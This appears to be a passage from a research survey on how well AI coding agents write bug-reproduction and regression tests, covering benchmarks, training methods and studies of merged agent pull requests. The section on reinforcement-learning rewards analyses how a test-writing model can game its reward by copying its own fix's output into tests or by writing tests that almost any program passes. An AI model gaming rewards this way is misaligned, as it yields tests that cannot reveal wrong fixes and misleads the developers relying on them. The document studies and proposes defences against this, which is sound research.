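SWT-bench would count this test as a success because it runs only the first two versions. But a wrong fix passes because the test never tries 21 items, and a correct fix fails because the test requires a particular exception that the issue doesn't mention.

### 82,579 patches for 619 issues

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *SWEPatchTest*. Their benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, taken from the repair benchmarks SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. For each task, they collected patches that 23 language model versions had written in coding agents, and labelled each patch correct or incorrect by whether it passed the benchmark's official tests.

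They then removed near-duplicates and kept at most 128 correct and 128 incorrect patches per task, choosing ones whose text differed as much as possible. That left 27,749 correct patches (about 45 per task) and 54,830 incorrect ones (about 89 per task).

Correct patches for the same issue can differ a great deal. In one issue from the Redis database, scripts passed large numbers in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain integers. One correct patch changes how the scripting code formats the number, and another changes a condition in a separate library for converting numbers to text. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but one that requires a call to a particular helper function might reject one of them.

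For one task, let T be the agent's tests, R the buggy code, G the reference fix, C the set of correct patches and W the set of wrong ones. Here exec(T, R) is P if all the tests pass, and F if the run finishes and at least one test fails consistently because of the code's behaviour. A run that times out or breaks for other reasons counts as neither. Three numbers describe the tests:

g = 1 if exec(T, R) = F and exec(T, R∘G) = P, and 0 otherwise

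c = |{p ∈ C : exec(T, R∘p) = P}| / |C|

w = |{p ∈ W : exec(T, R∘p) = F}| / |W|

For each task, g is 1 if the tests are fail-to-pass for the reference fix, c is the share of correct patches they accept, and w is the share of wrong patches they reject. Apart from runs without a verdict, c is 1 minus the RejectLegal rate that Liang and colleagues proposed, and w is their DetectFault rate. Lu and colleagues average each number over all 619 tasks. Their main score, the joint validation rate, is the share of tasks on which g, c and w all equal 1.

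The table shows five of the models, each in its own company's scaffold. "All three" is the joint validation rate.

| Model | Reference fix recognised | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with every correct patch accepted | Tasks with every wrong patch rejected | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 28.59% | 47.66% | 9.21% |
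| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 30.37% | 34.89% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 31.34% | 32.47% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 22.94% | 49.43% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.60% | 61.68% | 84.69% | 30.21% | 32.47% | 5.17% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were fail-to-pass for the reference fix (failing before it and passing after it) on 59.29% of tasks, but accepted every correct patch on only 28.59%. So on at least 30.7% of tasks, they accepted the reference fix but rejected another correct patch. A similar subtraction shows that on at least 11.6% of tasks, they were fail-to-pass for the reference fix but also accepted a wrong patch. Claude Opus 5's tests were fail-to-pass for the reference fix most often, and for them both minimums are about 36%.

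A high rejection rate can come from tests that reject nearly everything. Kimi K3's tests rejected every wrong patch on 49.43% of tasks, the highest share in the table, but were fail-to-pass for the reference fix on only 33.12%. So on at least 16% of tasks, they rejected every wrong patch without being fail-to-pass for the reference fix. Many of these tests were probably broken, like an `assert False`.

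The order of the leading models is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 57 of the 619 tasks (9.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.95 to 11.47%), but its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant.

### The Caddy test

Lu and colleagues examined in detail one of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, written for a bug in the web server Caddy. Caddy's `default_bind` setting determines the network addresses it listens on. When a user listed several addresses, Caddy failed to read the second one and did not start. According to the issue, the setting should accept several addresses, and individual sites should still be able to override it.

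The model's test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. But it also passes on patch 65, which the official tests reject, and fails on patch 13, which they accept. The reasons are small:

- The official tests check the order of the addresses, whereas the model's test ignores it.
- The model's test requires an error if `default_bind` is empty. Patch 13 doesn't produce one, and the official tests don't check for it.

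Over all the patches for this issue, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

The issue doesn't specify whether an error is required or whether the order matters. The model added the error requirement itself, so rejecting patch 13 for lacking one is hard to defend. But ignoring the order may be reasonable, and the official tests may be too strict. The benchmark counts both disagreements as errors by the model.

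### How hard the benchmark makes it to succeed

The 9.21% comes from a set of tasks with many of the easier ones removed, so it doesn't estimate how often a model's tests are good on ordinary issues. Lu and colleagues began with 1,144 tasks, of which 849 passed an automated check of their official tests. They then reviewed the results by hand and removed tasks for which a panel of models consistently wrote fail-to-pass tests, which left 619. If GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on all 230 tasks removed at this stage, its rate would be about 34%. The real figure would be lower, because a fail-to-pass test often misjudges other patches. On the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, for example, the model recognised the reference fix 87.43% of the time but met all three conditions only 16.17% of the time.

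The size of the pool matters even more. There are about 133 patches per task, and one wrong verdict is enough to fail. Suppose that a set of tests judges each patch correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance of judging all of them correctly is

0.99¹³³ ≈ 0.26

With 20 patches instead of 133, the chance of judging them all correctly would be about 82%. In practice the verdicts are not independent, since many patches share the same mistake, but adding patches still can't raise the score. Lu and colleagues therefore compare models only on a fixed pool of patches. A developer choosing among three candidate fixes doesn't need tests that would judge all 133 correctly.

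The averages for c and w don't have this problem, and they still show substantial errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected half of the correct patches, partly because many of the tests also failed on the reference fix. But even the tests that passed on the reference fix accepted at most 85% of the correct patches on average (50.20 / 59.29, which assumes that the other tests accepted none).

### When the official tests are too strict

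All these scores rely solely on the official tests to determine which patches are correct, but developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for official tests that reject reasonable fixes. One comes from a Django issue in which a date form field crashed when a user submitted an enormous year. The issue says the field should not crash, but the test requires it to return exactly the string `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, prevents the crash but fails the test.

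The researchers asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to read each issue and its tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. They checked this procedure on tasks already known to have fair or overly strict tests, none of which they had used to develop the prompt. It flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of those with fair tests. It also flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best systems on the Verified leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

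A low success rate could also mean that the flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests only where they required something the issue leaves open. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the fix but no tests of existing behaviour. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests.

Some of these patches may still be wrong, since loosening any test lets more patches pass. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen one requirement on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When the model could decline to change the tests, it declined on every unflagged task. That result is not fully independent of the flagging, because the same model had been one of the two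 judges.

### When the official tests are too lenient

Official tests can also miss wrong patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an issue from seaborn, a Python library for charts, where a function that fits a curve to x and y values had to handle missing values. The official test covers only data with missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. It passed the official test but failed when only x had a missing value.

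The researchers generated extra tests and compared each patch with the reference fix. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Lite and Verified, and 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had recorded as passing. Some of these were recorded as passing because the program that read the test log made errors when a test's name and result were on different lines, not because the tests were weak.

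The successor, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), searches for gaps more aggressively. First, a model wrote tests for code near the fix that the existing tests didn't run. Then a model made faulty versions of the reference fix that still passed, and wrote new tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents that the official tests had accepted, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). The previous leader on SWE-bench Verified dropped from 78.80% to 62.20% and fell to fifth place, behind a new leader with 65.40%.

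These new tests were too strict at first. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference fix. The 19.78% is the result after they corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected patches, about 15%. Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a password that isn't text. The reference fix does the conversion, but Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention this case.

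### How wrong labels change the scores

The two faults affect SWEPatchTest in different ways:

| Official tests | Wrong label | Effect on a good test | Effect on a poor test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too strict | Correct patches labelled incorrect | Lower rejection rate, because it accepts them | Gets credit if it has the same unnecessary requirement |
| Too lenient | Wrong patches labelled correct | Lower acceptance rate, because it rejects them | Gets credit if it has the same gap |

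In the Django date issue, an agent's test that checks only for the crash would lose credit for accepting the fix that returns the submitted values. In the seaborn issue, a test with a gap only in x would lose credit for rejecting the patch that raises an error. Tests that judge every patch correctly cannot earn the joint score if even one label is wrong. Lenient official tests also label some subtly wrong patches as correct, and the wrong patches that remain are easier to reject.

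Lu and colleagues tried to limit this by having a model grade the official tests for both faults, and dropped 270 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks (37%). That is close to the 35% that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, though the two lists may not contain the same tasks. The Caddy task passed the check even though its official tests require an order that the issue doesn't specify. Lenient tests are probably harder to spot by reading, and Yu, Cao and colleagues found them by running code. When they strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, agents' average success rate fell by 16.46 percentage points.

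Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's low acceptance rate, though. If a fifth of the patches labelled correct were wrong, roughly the share from SWE-ABS, and the model's tests rejected all of them, the tests would still have accepted only 50.2 of the 80 truly correct patches in every 100 labelled correct, or 63%.

### SWE-Mutation and OmniCode

Two other benchmarks add faulty versions of the code but no pool of alternative correct ones. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, used mutants, copies of the code with a deliberate fault. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 made them in four steps:

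1. It found the part of the reference fix that the developers' fail-to-pass tests run.
2. It inserted a fault there, following one of five patterns based on mistakes that models often make.
3. It ran the developers' tests and kept the mutant only if at least one fail-to-pass test failed.
4. It ran ten sets of tests written by a model, ranked the mutants by how often they escaped, and kept only those in the top half that had escaped more than three sets.

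This produced 2,636 mutants for 800 tasks. The detection rate is the share of mutants on which the agent's tests fail. When the agent has to improve an existing set of tests, the rate leaves out mutants that the old tests already caught:

detection rate = Σ |M_new \ M_old| / Σ |M \ M_old|

Here M is the set of mutants for a task, M_new is the set of those that the agent's tests catch, M_old is the set that the old tests catch, and the sums run over all tasks. The backslash means "without".

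Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of seven models, caught 71.71% of the mutants of the Python tasks when it wrote tests from scratch in Claude Code. But its tests failed before the reference fix and passed after it on only 40.40% of tasks. The detection formula doesn't require tests to pass on correct code, so the 71.71% may include mutants caught by tests that also fail on the correct fix.

Changing the scaffold from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code doubled DeepSeek-V3.1's share of fail-to-pass tests, from 10.20% to 20.40%, but raised its detection rate only from 36.15% to 39.09%. Sun and colleagues think that better editing tools help a model write tests that run, but that catching subtle faults depends more on the model.

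The seven models caught an average of 71.04% of mutants made by simple rules, such as swapping an operator, but only 39.81% of those made by the agent. Part of that gap exists because the fourth step selected mutants that model-written tests had missed.

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses real failed attempts instead. It collects up to three wrong patches per issue by running Agentless with four small models, and for Python it also has Gemini 2.5 Flash introduce a bug into the reference fix. An agent succeeds if its tests pass on the reference fix and fail on every wrong patch.

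The highest score across three languages was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 in SWE-agent on C++. Without the wrong patches, it would have been 43.8%. Including them lowered Qwen3-32B's C++ score from 22.7% to 4.5%. These drops overstate what wrong patches add to a benchmark like SWT-bench, because without them, tests only had to pass on the reference fix. A test that always passes would meet that requirement, but SWT-bench would already reject it for passing on the buggy code. The C++ results also come from only 44 tasks.

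A weak agent's failed attempt can leave much of the bug in place, so a fairly simple test may catch it. SWEPatchTest takes its wrong patches from stronger agents, and its pool of correct patches prevents a model from scoring well with tests so strict that they reject correct patches too.

### Training a model on its best tests

Scores like these can also select training data. Lu and colleagues took an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on chosen examples. The baseline learned from 1.9 billion tokens of recorded runs in which agents repaired bugs. Three other versions also learned from runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote tests:

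- The first added 2 billion tokens of runs selected because the tests recognised the reference fix.
- The second added 2 billion tokens from the same collection, selected for accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones.
- The third added another 2 billion tokens to the second, selected in the same way from a larger collection.

None of the training data came from repositories in the evaluation. The last three columns show the share of issues the model repaired, averaged over four attempts.

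| Training data | Reference fix recognised | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | All three | Repairs: Verified | Repairs: Multilingual | Repairs: Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair runs only | 8.89% | 25.28% | 20.75% | 1.29% | 67.53% | 55.08% | 46.56% |
| Plus tests selected by the reference fix | 39.26% | 43.98% | 59.00% | 2.26% | 69.47% | 62.05% | 48.97% |
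| Plus tests selected by many patches | 40.39% | 50.27% | 64.37% | 3.23% | 70.24% | 63.02% | 49.18% |
| Plus twice as many of these | 41.20% | 51.62% | 72.14% | 3.88% | 71.84% | 63.30% | 50.70% |

Most of the improvement in test writing came from including test-writing runs in the training data at all. The baseline, trained only on repairs, fixed two thirds of the issues in SWE-bench Verified but wrote a fail-to-pass test on less than a tenth of the SWEPatchTest tasks. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but learning to repair code evidently didn't make the model good at writing tests.

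Selecting runs by many patches instead of the reference fix raised acceptance by 6.3 points and rejection by 5.4. The joint score rose from 14 tasks to 20, but Lu and colleagues compare each version only with the baseline, so they don't test whether that difference is significant. The 95% intervals for acceptance and for rejection barely overlap between the two methods, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But these intervals account only for the choice of tasks, not for how much the results would change if someone trained the same model again.

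The choice of method changed repair scores by less than one point on each of the three benchmarks. The gains over the baseline were larger, but they may come from extra training data rather than from learning to test. The models with test-writing runs were trained on at least twice as much data as the baseline, and the experiment did not include a model trained on an extra 2 billion tokens of repair runs.

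### SWE-Tester: learning from developers' tests

Selecting runs by how their tests score on many patches takes a lot of work, because someone has to collect the patches and run the tests on them. In *SWE-Tester*, Soni, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) skipped this and trained models to imitate developers. They gathered 41,000 changes from public repositories, each of which resolved an issue and edited exactly one test file. About 23,000 were short enough for training. Each model received the issue, the code files that needed fixing and the old test file, and learned to produce the developers' edits to the tests.

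The researchers fine-tuned five open models and measured their success rate on SWT-bench Verified. For each issue, a model wrote up to 32 versions of a test, and the system chose among those that failed on the buggy code.

| Model | Edits that could be applied, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.01%, 84.76% | 0.23%, 6.24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.91%, 90.99% | 0.92%, 8.08% |
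| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.42%, 84.99% | 1.15%, 8.31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 30.95%, 84.99% | 1.39%, 11.79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 84.76%, 84.76% | 9.93%, 14.09% |

For three of the models, much of the gain probably came from learning to write edits in the required format. The largest model could already use the format, and it gained only 4.2 points. Gemma could already use it too, but its success rate rose from almost nothing to 8.08%, so training taught it more than the format. All the rates are low by current standards, and the models were already old when the paper appeared.

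Soni and colleagues did not check whether the developers' tests reproduced the bugs, because they had no working environment for many of the repositories. Some training examples may therefore have taught the models to write tests that pass on the buggy code. Developers' tests also have the faults described above, and a model that imitates them may learn to require exact error messages that do not appear in the issue.

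### Rewarding a test for agreeing with the agent's fix

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The obvious reward for a test-writing agent is 1 if its test fails on the buggy code and passes on its own fix, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't require a reference fix, but the easiest way for the agent to earn it is to copy its own code's output into the test as the expected result.

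Suppose that the agent's fix returns the right value for some input with probability q, and that the agent can work out the right value from the issue alone with probability s. Assume for simplicity that the two are independent, that two wrong values never coincide, and that every test fails on the buggy code. The average rewards are then:

| Source of the expected value | Reward for passing on the agent's own fix | Reward for passing on the reference fix |
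| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied from the agent's fix | 1 | q |
| Worked out from the issue | q · s | s |

With q = 0.8 and s = 0.7, copying scores 1 and working from the issue scores 0.56. A correct test that exposes a wrong fix scores 0, although it is the most useful kind of test.

If the same model also learns to write code that passes its tests, it can raise both rewards by writing tests that almost any program passes. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call this "permissiveness collapse". Requiring each test to fail on the buggy code would rule out the most trivial tests, but not those with copied expected values.

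Training methods avoid this by using something other than the model's own code to decide what is correct. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CURE, which trains one model both to write programs and to test them, without access to correct solutions. Liang and colleagues point out that CURE's main version still uses trusted tests for each training problem, which help label the model's programs as right or wrong and calculate the rewards for both tasks. A generated test can then earn credit for agreeing with those labels rather than with whatever the model wrote.

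*RM-RF* (2026) describes UTRL, which trains two models against each other. One learns to write tests that catch the other's mistakes, and the other learns to write code that passes those tests. A reward for making programs fail would also favour `assert False`, which fails every program, so such a method still needs to check that correct programs pass.

Nunez and Najafirad reward a test for how much information its results give about which programs are correct, as measured against trusted labels. Suppose there are four programs, two right and two wrong. A test that passes on the right ones and fails on the wrong ones provides one bit of information, while a test that passes on all four, or on none, provides zero. A test that does the reverse of the first also provides one bit, so the method gives a reward only if passing is positively correlated with being correct. Training on this reward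 raised the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt by 5.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7.1 for one with 14 billion, compared with the same models before this training. The problems were short and self-contained, unlike bugs in large repositories.

*ExecCritic* (2026) applies the idea to real repositories, with a reward much like the SWEPatchTest scores. A test gets no reward unless it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. If it meets this requirement, its reward rises with its balanced accuracy (the average of c and w in the notation above) on a set of candidate patches. Without the requirement, `assert False` would be rewarded for its balanced accuracy of 50%.

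Errors in the labels lead to errors in these rewards. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which examines rewards for coding agents, distinguishes tests that pass wrong solutions from tests that fail correct ones. If the trusted tests for seaborn have no case with a gap only in x, they will label the faulty patch correct, and training will penalise a generated test for rejecting it.

Even when the test has to pass on a reference fix, the model can have a reason to copy. In the example with q = 0.8 and s = 0.7, copying scores 0.8 and working from the issue scores 0.7. Copying scores higher whenever the model is better at writing the fix than at predicting the right answer from the issue. The copied test will often be correct, but it can never reveal that the fix is wrong. Training can prevent copying by having the model write the test before the fix.

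## Tests that stay in the repository

A benchmark discards an agent's test after a few runs, but a project that merges the test runs it again after later changes, possibly for years. Reviewers at Google wanted a test in the patch because it raised their confidence in the fix. Once merged, the test also has to fail if someone brings the bug back.

### How often agents' changes include tests

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed a test file. Among those that were merged, the share was 44%. These figures include new features and other work as well as bug fixes.

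The study has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether half is low. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) includes one. It covers 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 showed traces of a coding agent, such as a branch name or a co-author line, and the other 95,759 did not. Across all the repositories combined, test code changed in 60.1% of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of the human-authored ones.

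The combined figures are misleading because agents did more of their work in repositories where pull requests change tests less often. Suppose people include tests in 80% of their changes in one project and 30% in another, while agents do so in 85% and 40%. If nine tenths of the people's changes go to the first project and nine tenths of the agents' to the second, the totals are 75% for people and 44.5% for agents, even though agents include tests more often in both projects. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within the same repository, they estimated that 55.0% of agent-supported pull requests change test code in a typical repository, compared with 45.8% of human-authored ones.

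Agent-supported pull requests were also more likely than human-authored ones to add a new test, by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but less likely to modify an existing test, by 5 to 8 points, or delete one, by 1 to 4 points. Of the tests added in agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% contained no assertions of their own, compared with 10.6% in human-authored ones. Part of that gap may arise because the count ignores assertions inside helper functions, which human-written tests call more often.

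Both groups mix agent and human work. Developers may have revised an agent's tests before merging them, and some agents leave no trace, so their work can be counted as human. The typical repository was also small and young, with a median of 3 stars and an age of 1.3 years, so the pattern may not hold in large, established projects.

### What coverage leaves out

Dipongkor and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the executable lines added to the program that at least one test runs. They took merged pull requests from projects they could build and ran each project's whole test suite. If the agent had changed tests, they ran the suite again without those changes.

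| | Java | Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests: coverage by existing tests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| With test changes: coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| With test changes: coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests where the agent's tests raised coverage | 23 of 64 | 136 of 605 |
| Bug fixes where the agent's tests raised coverage | 8 of 29 | 25 of 141 |

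In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the new lines, so passing them did not show whether the change worked. Coverage was especially poor in blocks that catch exceptions, where 81% of the new Python lines were not run by any test. The Java results come from only ten repositories.

Most of the agents' test changes did not raise coverage. In Java, the existing tests had already reached full coverage in 42% of these cases. In Python that was rare, and three quarters of the pull requests without a coverage gain had added new tests. Dipongkor and colleagues don't know why those tests missed the changed code.

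For a bug fix, though, a test can be excellent without raising coverage. In the username validator, `assert isValid("name") == True` already ran the faulty line. The correct reproduction test runs the same line with `"name\n"`, so it adds no coverage, but only it fails on the old code. As the SWT-bench examples showed, a test can also run the faulty line and still pass on the old code if its input or expected value is wrong. Someone has to run the new test on the old code to see whether it fails, and neither Dipongkor and colleagues nor Milanese and colleagues did this.

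Milanese and colleagues measured coverage in 95 of their repositories. When a pull request changed both the program and its tests, the test suite ran 51.3% of the new lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in human-authored ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Low coverage therefore isn't unique to agents. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests ran less of the code they touched than the humans' tests did (44.5% compared with 55.6%), but only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups.

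*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) has agents write tests for a code change and runs those tests on the code from before and after the change. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code wrote tests that passed on the new version and failed on the old one in 77.5% of tasks. In another 19.9%, the tests passed on both versions. The passing tests had an average coverage of 76.8% but caught only 56.6% of mutants (small bugs introduced on purpose), so they apparently ran some code without detecting the bugs in it. The agents had explicit instructions to write tests, so these rates may not apply to tests they add to a fix unprompted.

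### Thirty merged performance fixes

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied fixes in which agents tried to make slow or wasteful code more efficient, and ran the agents' merged tests on the old code. They identified 1,262 pull requests of this kind. Agents changed a test file in 37% of the fixes, and 11% included a performance test or benchmark.

The researchers then chose 30 merged fixes that included a test change. The pull request's own tests could run on the unfixed code in 28 cases, and all of them passed in 17 of those cases. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the unfixed code for a performance reason.

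A time limit in a test is useful only if the old code exceeds it. In a pull request for the build tool rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allows 100 milliseconds to process 100 file paths. The old code needed about 41 microseconds, so the test would pass even if that code became 2,000 times slower. Devin added a more useful test to the scheduling software Cal.com. It allows 2 seconds for a calculation that, according to the pull request, used to take about 6 seconds and now takes 70 milliseconds. The test would catch a return to the old algorithm, but not a slowdown that stays under 2 seconds.

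When Qi and colleagues measured the 30 merged fixes, 18 met their criterion for improvement, 3 fell short of the claimed gain, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the code slower. The researchers also generated new tests for the changed lines and found that 14 fixes had altered the program's behaviour in ways the description didn't mention. In the Java library java-util, for example, a faster search failed to find a key if the user had inserted the keys in descending order. The project later fixed this.

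The 17 out of 28 figure can't be used as an estimate for ordinary bugs. A performance fix should leave the program's output unchanged, so a sound test of that output passes both before and after the fix. Such a test is still worth keeping because it can show that the faster code gives the same answers. An ordinary bug usually produces a wrong answer or a crash, which one assertion can detect, while a performance test needs a suitable workload and a limit that works on different machines. More tests for ordinary bugs would therefore probably fail on the old code. The 30 fixes also weren't a random sample, since the researchers selected ones they could build and measure easily.

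Projects merged these changes with tests that provided no evidence for the claimed improvement. So for ordinary bugs too, a test in a merged fix doesn't show that anyone ran it on the old code.

### Faults that merged tests protect

A test that passes on wrong code does more damage after the merge. Charoosaei and colleagues generated tests for code with inserted faults, and 8 to 17% of the tests were fault-enforcing, meaning they required the faulty behaviour. In 92 of the 145 changes studied, at least one inserted fault led to such a test.

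The researchers then followed these fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later history. After each later merged change, they put the same fault into the updated code and ran the test on two versions, one with the fault and one without. The test still enforced the fault if it passed on the version with the fault and failed on the other. They called each fault and its test a pair:

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
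| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs followed | 587 | 279 | 1,614 |
| Test still enforced the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| A later change rewrote the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| One of the project's own tests caught the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The last row overlaps with the others because the researchers kept following a pair after a developers' test had caught the fault. The generated tests eventually detected the fault in only 7 of the 2,480 pairs, all in pandas.

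A fault-enforcing test fails when someone corrects the fault. In the earlier SciPy example, if a developer restores the reversed check, the function works again but the test fails because it still requires an error. The developer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and might undo a good correction if they trust the test. Charoosaei and colleagues did not observe developers in this situation, so their data don't show how often this happens or how much time developers lose.

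The researchers also simulated a project that keeps merging faulty changes along with tests that enforce the faults. In some simulations, the code contained more than 20 faults at once. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83 to 92% of the inserted faults. The project's own tests detected 14 to 30% of the faults individually. They may have detected more, but the researchers could not attribute the remaining test failures to a single fault.

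These persistence rates partly result from the method. The researchers put the fault back after every change, and nobody could read a suspicious test and delete it. They had also selected faults that the project's tests missed at the start, so it is less surprising that those tests caught few of them later. The experiment shows that ordinary development seldom exposes such a test by accident, but it is weaker evidence of how long one would last in a project whose developers review their tests.

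### Tests that still pass after the behaviour changes

A correct test can become useless when the program changes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEBench, a benchmark built from 314 past changes to ten Java projects. The agent receives the changed program with the old tests and must update the tests.

One change to jsoup, a library for reading HTML, altered where the library puts line breaks when formatting a page. Several tests failed because they were written for the old layout. Another test, `unwrap()`, still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing the result, so it could not check the new layout. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted text directly and added a test for a case that no existing test covered. Shang and colleagues call these three kinds of test breaking, stale and missing, respectively.

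They scored agents on whether they changed the same tests as the developers, or added tests in the same files. Precision P is the share of the agent's changes that match the developers', and recall R is the share of the developers' changes that the agent also made. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Codex CLI with GPT-5.3 Codex had a precision of 32.7% and a recall of 43.6% on stale tests, which gives an F1 of 37.4%. The averages for seven combinations of model and scaffold were:

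| Kind of test | What happens after the change | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking | The existing test fails | 59.9% |
| Missing | No test covers the new behaviour | 52.9% |
| Stale | The existing test still passes | 35.8% |

All seven combinations did worst on stale tests, and their overall scores were within four points of each other. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' practice of running the tests and repairing those that fail, which misses stale tests because they still pass. The prompt may have contributed, since it allowed the agent to stop once the relevant tests passed and covered the changed code, and a stale test can do both.

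The scoring also counts only the developers' choices as correct. An agent that left `unwrap()` alone and checked the new line breaks in a separate test would miss the stale test, even if its suite protected the new behaviour equally well. Still, the results fit Milanese and colleagues' finding that agent-supported pull requests modify existing tests less often than human-authored ones, though that comparison doesn't show how many untouched tests needed updating.

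### Finding the old tests that matter

Existing tests help an agent even when they don't cover the reported bug. Suppose an agent tries to fix the username validator by making `isValid` return `False` for every name. The new test for a trailing newline passes, but the old test fails because it requires `"name"` to be valid.

In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a software framework for numerical computing, between 44.1% and 65.4% of each agent's failed attempts broke an existing test. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failed attempts, all the tests it had added passed but an existing test broke.

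Running every old test can take too long in a large project, and showing them all to a model is impractical. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, describe TestPrune, a tool that picks a small set for each issue:

1. A model reads the issue and names the functions that probably contain the bug.
2. The model picks test files that are likely to use those functions. TestPrune runs the tests in them and records which lines of the suspicious functions each test reaches.
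3. TestPrune selects the test that reaches the most lines, removes those lines from consideration and repeats. If more than three tests tie, the model chooses among them.

Suppose the suspicious functions have five lines. Test A runs lines 1 to 4, test B runs lines 1 to 3 and test C runs line 5. TestPrune takes A and then C, and drops B because it reaches nothing new. (In a second version of the procedure, TestPrune ranks tests by their total coverage without removing lines already reached.)

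On average, the set of tests TestPrune selected was more than 1,000 times smaller than the full suite and reached 71% of the buggy lines that the full suite reaches. The test generator Otter reproduced 6.2 to 9.0% more issues when given the selected tests. Using them to check patches raised the number of issues resolved by 9.4 to 12.9% for Agentless and by 8.0 to 9.4% for two agents, SWE-agent and Trae Agent. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would take a system from 40% of issues to 44%. TestPrune added $0.02 per issue with GPT-4o and $0.05 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are old, and newer agents may be better at finding the relevant tests themselves.

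TDAD, the tool by Alonso and colleagues, starts from the code that the agent changes instead of the issue. It analyses the repository in advance and links each source file to the tests that may depend on it. Each link gets a score:

score = 0.7 · w + 0.3 · c

Here w depends on the type of link and c on how reliable the link is. A test that directly tests the changed code scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.965. One that reaches the code through other functions scores about 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file scores about 0.49. TDAD writes the links to a text file. After making a fix, the agent searches this file for the tests connected to its changes, runs them and repairs what it broke.

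Test-first instructions alone had made the agent's patches break more existing tests. With the map added, the patches broke 155 tests (1.8% of those that ran), compared with 562 (6.1%) under the default prompt. But the number of patches that broke at least one test hardly changed, at 26 of 86 under the default prompt and 25 of 74 with the map. With the map, the agent also submitted fewer patches and resolved 29 issues instead of 31.

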